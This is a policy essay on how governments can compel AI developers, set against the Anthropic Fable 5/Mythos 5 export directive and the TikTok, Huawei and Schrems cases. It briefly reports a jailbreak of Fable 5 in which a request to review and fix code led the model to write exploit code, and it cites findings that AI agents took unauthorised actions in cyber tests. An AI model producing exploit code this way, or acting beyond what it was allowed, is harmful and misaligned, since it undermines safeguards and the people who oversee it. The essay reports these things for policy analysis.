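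A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was available to the public and had extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use the model to find and repair flaws. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

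Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to the White House. Kessler later declined to confirm this and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

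At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence to export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

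| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | Public, worldwide | US organisations, with foreign partners waiting |
| 10 September | Public, worldwide | The EU's cybersecurity agency has access too |

About 200 organisations had received an older version, Mythos Preview, in the spring, and at least two of them, Dragos and Cisco, still had it after the US order, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

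Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials during the negotiations that followed. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He could use the export regulations to decide which individual organisations could be Anthropic's customers, and he kept the right to change the list "at any time" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

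On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. The law firm Spencer Fane quotes the letter's last paragraph, in which Commerce says it may bring back the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The detailed terms have not been made public.

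Anthropic published a version of its commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It will give designated American agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell the agencies quickly about serious jailbreaks, send them its threat reports before publishing them, and give them computing power for testing.

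Here, compulsion makes a disclosure promise more credible. Before June, Anthropic shared models with American testers voluntarily. Now it could lose every foreign customer for its best model if it breaks its promises to the testers. It faces no comparable penalty for breaking its promises to testers in London or Brussels, so if the two sets of promises conflict, it will probably keep the American ones.

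The reporting condition also affects foreign users. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to investigate misuse, a policy that predates the directive. It has now committed to telling the US government if it finds malicious activity in a foreign customer's account.

### The case for the directive and the case against it

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Rozenshtein reports a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner showed that users could get past Fable 5's guardrails, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. According to Sacks, the government then reluctantly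 imposed the export control as a last resort.

The design of Anthropic's public model supports the government's concern. Only safeguards separate it from Mythos, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to release widely, so a general way to bypass them would give everyone access to Mythos. Two days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous releases.

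In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that nobody had found a general one. When it later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over minor ones would halt releases across the industry.

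Anthropic seems to have had the stronger case on the technical question. The government has published no evidence that the jailbreak gave anyone abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Kessler said risk assessment is the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and found both extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had classified information about who was trying to exploit Fable 5.

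The ban was also a poor match for the danger. A jailbreak works as well for a criminal in the United States as for one abroad, and the order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped fix the problem. In Lutnick's defense, he was using the only law he had. Export controls apply to foreigners and exports, and no federal law lets him recall a model from Americans.

Whether officials gave Anthropic a real chance to respond is still disputed. Reuters' source close to the company said the government first contacted Anthropic on the day of the letter, which would have left it a few hours. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick exactly when officials had first raised their concerns, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018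 Act requires before the government names something an emerging technology. Lutnick had relied on that part of the Act, and an export control expert told Reuters it was the first time Commerce had done so.

He had also relied on the regulation about military intelligence users, which covers a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk of such users getting the models had a factual basis, but found no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

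Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order as proof that he had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable abilities. But two weeks later it also pressured OpenAI, which weakens that explanation.

A government needs a way to act within hours if a dangerous bypass starts to spread, and public rulemaking takes months. That need justifies an emergency letter much better than it justifies what came after. Lutnick set no expiry date, published no test that Anthropic had to pass, and ended the order with private terms. The June process had neither the outside assessment nor the protection against political favouritism that Amodei had proposed.

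### OpenAI's request and the customer's lawsuit

On 26 June, the day of the partial release of Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to "a small group of trusted partners". It limited the release at the government's request and had given the government the partners' names. There was no known letter or licence requirement. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step towards wider availability, but said that government reviews of this sort were not sustainable, according to Axios.

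A request was probably enough because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February was meant to work in roughly the same way. This time the pressure worked, and because OpenAI had acted on a request, a foreign institute that had expected early access to GPT-5.6 would have had no order to challenge.

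One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the directive. The American company had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. No ruling on whether remote access is an export is publicly known.

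The government therefore keeps an untested power. As in the iPhone cases, it got most of what it wanted without risking a precedent against it. The next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertain law and the same prison terms, and will have Anthropic's immediate compliance as an example.

### What happened to foreign testers

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had spent weeks asking for access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the European Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. The two sides were still negotiating secure arrangements when Lutnick's letter arrived. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July, after the controls had ended, the Commission said the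 invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access".

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA got Mythos 5 in September. That was about 100 days after the offer, and the export controls had been in force for only 18 of those days. Negotiations over security account for some of the rest. But after 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government over which foreign partners could join, so the end of the licence requirement didn't return the decision to Anthropic alone.

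Britain was in a stronger position but did no better in June. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. When the letter arrived, the British government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. AISI was one of the few bodies outside the United States that knew the safeguards well enough to judge the disputed jailbreak, but the letter made no exception for government testers, so AISI was shut out while the two sides were still arguing.

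AISI regained access. By early August it had published findings that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during cyber tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Then, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic has not explained why it withheld the model from AISI. ENISA's September access was also to the older Mythos 5. On 2 September Lutnick told an interviewer, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

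Nothing public links the two events. OpenAI gave AISI its GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time, which suggests there was no general American ban on British testing. Anthropic may have been short of time, it may have sensed the administration's mood and avoided a risk, or it may have received an informal request. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the result for AISI was the same in each case. The Next Web treats the next launch as the test of whether this was an exception, but Anthropic's conduct then would not show whether it was free to choose.

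The June letter also created a conflict with the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission can demand a model for evaluation. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, asks whether the EU has any authority over Mythos, but Fable 5 is on sale there. If the Commission demanded access to Fable 5 while an American licence requirement was in force, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could face an EU fine of 3%, or $1.5 billion, for refusing. Its executives, who live in the United States, could face prison there for providing access without a licence. They would comply with the American requirement and contest the fine.

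Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes the irony that NSPM-11, signed a week before the letter, requires that no vendor be able to cut off AI that the American military depends on. Allied governments had no such protection against the United States.

### China's controls on data, technology and people

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. In serious cases a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan, or about $700,000, and lose its business licence. A Chinese developer that had promised to cooperate with a foreign investigation would still need approval before handing over such data.

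Whether Article 36 applies depends largely on who requests the data. The European Commission can fine developers under the AI Act, so it looks like a law enforcement body, and a Chinese company would have good reason to seek approval before giving it safety records. Article 36 probably doesn't cover a research institute that only runs tests, as AISI does. Other rules could still restrict what companies send to such an institute, because Chinese companies must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, and officials decide what counts as important.

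China's technology export controls cover know-how. The commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. In 2020, during American attempts to force a sale of TikTok, it added technology for recommending content to users and some AI interface technology. Those entries predate ChatGPT, but officials could extend the list to training methods. A company needs preliminary approval before it holds substantive negotiations over a restricted technology, so a Chinese lab might need permission even to discuss the terms of a foreign inspection.

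Article 12 of China's Export Control Law of 2020 gives the authorities a power close to the American "is informed" letter. They can notify an exporter that an unlisted item may endanger national security, and the exporter must then apply for a licence. The article covers services as well as goods and technologies. Remote use of a model is a service even if it isn't a transfer of technology, so Beijing would avoid most of the American argument over remote access.

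Chinese officials can also stop people who know the evidence from travelling. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported that some staff at the developer DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. The Financial Times reported that in March 2026 China barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

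These limits have no published text, so a foreign government can't look up whom they cover. They would weaken any inspection that depends on questioning engineers, because documents rarely explain why a team skipped a test or trusted a result. An engineer who must brief officials after each trip will also be careful about what they say on the trip.

The closest precedent for a foreign inspection is in accounting. American law requires inspectors to check the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, and for more than a decade China refused to let them see audit papers held in China. Chinese companies listed in New York therefore could not meet a condition of their listing, whatever they had promised investors. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove such companies from American exchanges. The companies' willingness to comply had hardly mattered until Beijing itself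 had something to lose. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and by December the inspectors reported full access.

### What a foreign inspector could still get

Published information generally falls outside the American export regulations. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by publishing a safety report worldwide, including in China, than by sending a detailed confidential version to one foreign institute. This weakens disclosure promises because inspectors most need what a responsible developer won't publish, such as the prompts that defeat a safeguard or the parts of the training data that taught a model to write attacks.

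A test score or a record that a test took place is unlikely on its own to count as controlled technology, but the risk grows as more detail is disclosed. Under the regulations, a "release" includes a foreign person's inspection of an item if it reveals controlled technology, so a foreign inspector who read unpublished training code in a Californian office could trigger the deemed-export rule even if they took nothing away. Commerce would first have to place that code under export controls, but the June letter shows that it can try to do so in an afternoon.

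The position is partly reversed for Chinese developers. Many of them publish their weights, so a British or Japanese institute can download the finished model and test it for as long as it likes, without the developer's help or Beijing's approval. Neither can switch off a downloaded copy. But the weights don't include training records or the results of the developer's pre-release tests, and they don't give access to stronger models that the company hasn't released. Access to all of these depends on the rules above.

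An order to cut off access is easy to notice because the model stops answering. The foreign institute can warn its government that day, which limits the harm compared with a secret breach. The larger problem is timing. The 18-day ban would still leave the model available for about 95% of a year, which might satisfy a commercial customer, but a safety inspector would lose access during the same 18 days that the American government said the model was dangerous.

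## How outsiders have judged promises made under state power

Courts and governments had to decide whether to trust companies under a foreign state's power long before the question arose for AI. TikTok promised to keep Americans' data away from China, Huawei promised not to spy through its telephone equipment, and American companies promised to protect data they received from Europe. In each dispute, courts and governments came to focus less on whether the company was sincere than on what its government could make it do.

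### TikTok's offer to the United States

TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, is owned by ByteDance, which has much of its staff in China. American officials feared that China would order ByteDance to hand over data about Americans or to secretly change what Americans saw. In 2021 and 2022 TikTok negotiated with CFIUS, the committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments, over a plan known as Project Texas. The D.C. Circuit (2024) described the plan's terms.

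TikTok set up a separate American subsidiary, TTUSDS, to control Americans' data. Under TikTok's proposed agreement with the US government, the government would approve the subsidiary's senior managers. Oracle, an American cloud company, would store the data and inspect the source code, including the algorithm that recommends videos. The government could also order TikTok to shut down in the United States in some circumstances, such as if it deployed unreviewed code. TikTok submitted its last draft in August 2022 and put some of the measures into effect without waiting for an agreement.

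The plan was meant to make the company unable to break its promises, but officials thought it left too many gaps. ByteDance would still receive some categories of American data, and could see more under limited-access rules. Its engineers, including some in China, would keep writing the code. Officials doubted that Oracle could review all of it, and argued that even a complete review would miss Chinese influence exerted through the app's commercial features. They also predicted that TTUSDS staff would not resist Chinese demands, and complained that the shutdown power applied only to certain breaches, not whenever intelligence agencies saw a danger.

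Congress then passed a law in April 2024 that barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. TikTok sued, arguing that the agreement would have protected Americans with less harm to free speech.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that the agreement would have reduced the risk somewhat, but upheld the law. The judges reasoned that the government would ultimately have had to trust ByteDance, and that officials had good grounds to doubt both the company's good faith and their own ability to catch it cheating. The court relied heavily on China's power over ByteDance. Chinese law requires companies to help the security services, and ByteDance had an internal Communist Party committee with at least 138 members in its Beijing office in 2022, including senior managers.

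There was less evidence of what China had done. Former employees said that TikTok staff had shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance staff in China could access. The U.S. government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, but said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content in other countries at China's demand. The judges found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content on Chinese orders.

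In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld the law on the narrower ground of data collection. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to spy through the app because it had better ways of getting the information. The Court replied that Congress may act on a reasonable prediction, "even if China has not yet leveraged its relationship with ByteDance". In the terms used earlier, officials had good evidence that an order would succeed (a high c) but little about how often one would come (p), and the Court let Congress estimate p itself.

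The justices relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that because the government had shown the courts classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers couldn't see. He also objected to the government's argument about manipulation, writing that one person's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion".

TikTok's best objection is that the courts never really tested the government's predictions. The D.C. Circuit treated most of the dispute, including whether Oracle's review would work, as a matter of judgment and deferred to officials. It is hard to see what a company could offer under that approach, since none can prove how its staff would behave under future pressure. Specialists were also divided, and *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported TikTok. But TikTok damaged its own case when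 its witnesses, trying to show that a sale was impossible, described an American app so closely tied to ByteDance that it couldn't compete without sharing data.

Later events make the danger look less urgent than Congress had suggested. Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) reports that TikTok went offline in the United States for a matter of hours and then came back. President Biden left enforcement to President Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020 but repeatedly postponed enforcement.

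In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance owns 19.9%, just below the 20% stake at which the law treats a company as controlled from China. Oracle protects American users' data, and the venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on it.

Much of this resembles the plan that officials rejected in 2022. The main change is that American and other non-Chinese investors now control the company, which matters because a Chinese order to ByteDance no longer automatically binds the people running the American app. But the law also forbids cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm, and it leaves the president to decide whether a sale meets that condition, so a political decision settled whether the arrangement was safe enough.

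### Huawei and the inspectors in Banbury

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, made a plainer promise in May 2019, when its chairman, Liang Hua, said in London that the company would sign "no-spy" agreements with governments and commit its equipment to "no-spy, no back-door standards" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). He made the same offer to Washington three weeks later, according to WRVO's *Huawei Chairman Willing To Sign A 'No-Spy' Deal With The United States* (2019).

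Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2020) wrote that China's National Intelligence Law could be used to order Huawei to act in ways harmful to Britain. This was the British government's main legal concern, and a signed commitment from Huawei could not resolve it. The law was only one of the NCSC's reasons for calling Huawei a "high risk vendor". The agency's published criteria also include the company's market share, the quality of its engineering, its past behaviour, its home state's capacity for cyber attacks, and that state's formal and informal influence over it.

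Britain had a much better safeguard than a pledge. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, known as HCSEC, where British staff examined its products for the government and the phone companies. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, and the NCSC directed its work. The roughly 40 staff had the security clearance that Britain requires of its own intelligence officers. A board supervised the centre, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that it was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

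This worked well enough for several years. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, concluded that Huawei's risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". By 2017–18 the board could give "only limited assurance", according to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*. The centre had found more problems as its methods improved.

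The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* gives the most detail. In 2019 the centre completed 42 product evaluations and found serious, basic flaws, such as default passwords and software that an attacker could crash remotely. When Huawei fixed one set of critical flaws in home broadband equipment, it introduced another major problem. Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of the same 5G base station, so the inspectors had to examine each version separately.

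The inspectors also had to check that the phone network ran the same software they had read, by confirming that Huawei's source code compiled into the program installed on the equipment. By the end of 2019 they had done this for eight builds, each of which needed a special project. Huawei's frequent large updates made the work harder, because a clean inspection result applies only to the version inspected.

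The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* quoted the same finding from the year before. The finding clears Huawei of what the inspectors could test, but it doesn't show how the company would respond to a future order. A deliberate flaw would also be hard to recognise among so many accidental ones.

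Even so, Britain decided in January 2020 to accept the risk. It barred high-risk vendors from the sensitive core of the phone network and limited them to 35% of the rest, and its cyber security experts were satisfied that this was safe. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also judged that the decision was based on valid principles of risk management.

Four months later the United States changed its export rules to cover anything Huawei had designed with controlled American technology, however little of it the product contained. The NCSC concluded that Huawei could no longer send some of its own equipment and designs to Banbury, because the centre belonged to a Huawei company on the American blacklist. Huawei could solve this problem by separating the centre from that company, and later did. But Huawei would also have to replace its chips and design tools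 with unfamiliar ones, and the NCSC doubted that any inspectors could gain confidence in products built that way in a hurry.

On 14 July 2020 UK ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered the phone companies to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) attributed the decision to the American sanctions.

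Sceptics thought the technical reasons were a cover for giving in to Washington. Vince Cable, a former business secretary, later said that Britain had acted because the Americans told it to, though he had left office in 2015 and did not witness the decision. The NCSC's technical reasoning holds up, and it had warned in January that more sanctions could change its advice. But the American government wanted Huawei out of allied networks and wrote a rule that made it very hard for Britain to keep it in, so both explanations can be true.

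The case is most useful for AI because of how the inspection failed. Huawei let the inspectors in and they were good at their work, but an export rule from a third country, the United States, still made the arrangement unworkable. An American rule also cut off the British AI institute's access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, though in that case the rule applied to an American company.

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes a smaller weakness, a contractual matter that in practice limited the NCSC's freedom during 2020 to choose which products the centre inspected. Even with a yearly audit, a company that owns the inspection centre can affect the inspectors' work through ordinary business dealings.

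Relying on a supplier first and excluding it later is expensive. In July 2026 the research firm GSMA Intelligence estimated that removing Chinese equipment from the European Union's networks would cost up to $46 billion, about three times the European Commission's figure (Huang 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*). GSMA Intelligence belongs to the trade body of the phone companies that would pay for the removal, so its estimate may be high. This cost is part of L in the earlier formula, and it grows every year that a country keeps buying from the supplier.

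### Europeans' data in the United States

The European case tested American promises. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, an Austrian law student named Max Schrems complained to Ireland's data regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. European law allows such transfers only if the data keeps roughly the protection it has in Europe. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement Facebook had relied on for the transfers.

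Companies then used two replacements. One was Privacy Shield, a new agreement between the Commission and the American government. The other was a set of standard contract clauses, written by the Commission, in which the company receiving the data promised to protect it. The Court ruled on both in *Schrems II* in July 2020.

The judges reasoned that contracts bind only the parties that sign them. Whatever Facebook's American parent company promised its Irish subsidiary, the National Security Agency could still use Section 702. The Court upheld the clauses on the condition that a company sending data abroad checks whether the receiving country's law lets the recipient keep its promise. If it does not, the company must add protections that work or stop sending the data, and regulators must step in if it does neither.

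The Court also struck down Privacy Shield. Section 702 set no clear limits on the surveillance of foreigners, and the secret court approved whole programmes instead of individual targets. A presidential directive told the agencies to respect foreigners' privacy but gave foreigners no rights they could enforce before a judge. Privacy Shield had added an ombudsperson to hear complaints, but that official worked for the State Department and had no power to bind the intelligence agencies.

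The judges in Schrems's case found that American law fell short of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he did not have to show that anyone had read his messages. American officials objected that most companies hold nothing that an intelligence agency would want. European regulators partly accepted this in guidance from 2021, which lets a company consider how a foreign law works in practice. But a company can't rely solely on never having received a demand, and it can't use that experience as evidence at all if a gag order would stop it from talking about demands.

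The same guidance says that encryption protects data when only someone in Europe holds the key. The regulators could not find an effective technical protection for data sent to a foreign cloud provider that has to read it to provide the service. Chatbots normally work this way, because the developer's computers have to read a prompt to answer it.

In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers, after finding that Meta's contracts and extra safeguards had not solved the problem. By the time the order was due to take effect, a third arrangement had replaced Privacy Shield.

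That arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, rests on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2022. The order limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for a list of purposes. It also created a two-stage complaints process, ending in a Data Protection Review Court whose judges come from outside the government and whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. People who complain never learn whether the agencies were watching them, because the court tells every complainant that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

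Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the new court was not independent, since it sits within the executive branch, and that agencies could still collect data in bulk without a judge's advance approval. The General Court rejected his case in September 2025. It held that the Attorney General could dismiss the judges only for good cause and that review after the fact was enough.

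When the EU's General Court rejected Philippe Latombe's challenge to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, it assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission adopted it. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which was meant to check whether US intelligence agencies followed the rules. Their removal left the board without a quorum. Latombe appealed in October 2025 to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier EU-US data transfer arrangements.

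Schrems and his supporters argue that a president can withdraw the safeguards as easily as an earlier one granted them. This is their strongest point, because the framework depends on the same kind of executive promise that the lenders in North and Weingast's account had learned to distrust. American critics fairly reply that Europe holds foreigners to a standard its own members may not meet. EU law leaves national security mainly to the member states, whose intelligence agencies face no comparable test before receiving data from elsewhere in the Union.

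The EU has at least applied its test to other countries. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for letting staff in China open Europeans' data without showing that Chinese law protected it adequately. TikTok said it had never received a request for Europeans' data from the Chinese authorities, but the regulator didn't need to prove otherwise to fine it. TikTok had also said during the inquiry that it stored no such data in China, then corrected this in April 2025 after finding that some had been stored there. TikTok appealed.

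### The criteria, and what counted as evidence

The breadth of the state's powers mattered in all of these cases. The European judges objected that Section 702 set no clear limits for foreigners, and the American judges objected that Chinese law covered almost any company and any request. If Parliament or Congress defines a power narrowly, foreign customers can plan around it more easily because they can work out which of their data or products it doesn't cover.

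Independent review and remedies mattered most in Europe, where people had to be able to complain to a body whose decisions bound the intelligence agencies. Access to independent review also explains why Apple and Anthropic, which could take their disputes to court, were better placed than a Chinese company would be. But a company's right to sue protects its foreign users only if the company chooses to sue and its interests match theirs. The Data Protection Review Court hears complaints only from countries that the Attorney General has designated, which include the EU's members, Britain and Switzerland, so a Japanese or Brazilian user of an American chatbot can't use it.

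Secrecy worked against the companies in every case. TikTok could not show that it had never obeyed a hidden order, and European regulators give little weight to a clean record if the law could have kept a bad one secret. Huawei's openness about its code helped with engineering flaws, but outsiders still could not tell what Beijing might ask of the company next.

None of these decisions required proof of past abuse. The European judges relied almost entirely on capability, while the American judges relied mainly on it but also considered some evidence of past data access and censorship abroad. Britain took capability as a reason to limit Huawei, used ten years of inspection to decide how strict the limits should be, and then changed its mind because it could no longer inspect.

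Judging promises without waiting for proof of abuse is sensible when the risk may appear only in a crisis. The US Department of Justice (2024) argued that China would have reason to exploit TikTok at moments of extreme importance, so a decade without abuse would prove little. Demanding proof would also favour secretive states. An American surveillance court opinion, published in 2023, disclosed that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches of Section 702 data. No Chinese court has published anything similar, but that is not evidence that Chinese agencies make fewer mistakes.

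But almost every state fails a capability test. A European ministry could say of an American developer nearly everything that the D.C. Circuit said of ByteDance: the American government can compel the developer, the developer's staff would probably comply, and outsiders can't monitor the company well enough to notice. The test is useful only if it also covers how hard the power is to use and who would find out.

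The table compares states on those terms. Its entries for supplying, altering, disclosing and withholding show how broad each state's powers are, and those on silence cover secrecy. The export laws listed for Britain, Australia and the EU mainly concern military and dual-use technology, and none is known to have been used against an AI developer. "Secret" means the law or the state's practice prevents outsiders from finding the answer.

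| | United States | China | United Kingdom | Australia | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply | Defense Production Act, Title I; untested on usage policies | National Defense Mobilization Law, after a declared mobilisation | Civil Contingencies Act 2004; emergency rules lapse after 30 days | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018; directions in serious incidents | Commission can only ask; France can requisition under a 2023 law |
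| Alter | No express law; a judge refused an All Writs Act order in 2016 | Regulators approve public chatbots; any private orders are secret | Technical capability notice | Technical capability notice, but no "systemic weakness" | AI Act, Article 93: Commission can require risk reduction |
| Disclose | Warrants, national security letters, Section 702 | National Intelligence Law; Data Security Law, Article 35 | Warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Warrants; assistance notices under the 2018 Act | AI Act, Articles 91–92; national laws |
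| Withhold | "Is informed" letter, used on Anthropic in June 2026 | Export Control Law, Article 12; Data Security Law, Article 36 | Export Control Act 2002 | Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 | AI Act, Article 93 (withdrawal from the EU market); export licences |
| Stay silent | Gags on letters and Section 702; counts only in ranges | Duty to keep intelligence work secret | Company needs permission to reveal a notice | Up to five years in prison for revealing a notice | No gag in the AI Act; cross-border evidence orders are confidential |
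| Independent review before use | Judge for each warrant; none for letters; yearly for Section 702 | No independent court | Judicial Commissioner approves each notice | No judge; expert assessment if the company asks | None for Commission requests; EU courts afterwards |
| Remedy for foreigners | Data Protection Review Court, for designated countries only | No independent remedy | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Ordinary courts; no special tribunal | Data protection complaints; remedies against national spies vary |
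| Documented use against a company | Yahoo, Lavabit, Anthropic; Section 702 orders to AI developers are secret | US officials cite censorship abroad by ByteDance; use of the intelligence law is secret | Apple, confirmed November 2026; other notices are secret | No capability notices in the first years' police figures | AI Act powers enforceable only since August 2026 |

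## What a developer can do to limit what it could be forced to do

Courts and governments judged TikTok, Huawei and Facebook largely by what a state could make them do. A developer can change part of that judgment in advance by giving up abilities that a state might want to use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls such a step a foreclosure guarantee because it removes an option, whereas tying one's hands only adds a penalty for using it. The paper, which is about how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, warns that a government's intentions can change with its personnel, which would undo even a sincere promise. A developer's foreign customers have the same worry about both the company's leaders and the host state's.

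| Device | Demands it resists | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not holding the information | Disclose | An order to start collecting it |
| Giving up control after delivery | Withhold, alter, disclose | Ageing models, reliance on rented computers |
| Splitting control of the weights | Supply, alter, disclose | Allied states, a running copy, retraining |
| Promising notice and a court challenge | Mainly disclose | Gag orders, losing in court |
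| Corporate structure | Disclose | Control from the parent company's country |
| Public tripwires | Stay silent, secret alteration | An order to leave the tripwire alone |
| Leaving a market | Foreign orders to alter or disclose | The developer's own host state |

### Not holding the information

A developer can decline to record conversations, delete them quickly, or encrypt them under a key that only the customer holds. In the last case, the customer's systems unlock stored files only while the model needs them, so a warrant served on the developer produces unreadable data. The customer can also end access at any time by withdrawing the key.

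Live conversations are harder to protect. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, but with a chatbot the recipient is the developer's computer. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, but it is still much too slow for a large model. Confidential computing is faster and processes the prompt inside a sealed part of the chip that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to open. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts which AI security work mattered most, and confidential computing came fourth.

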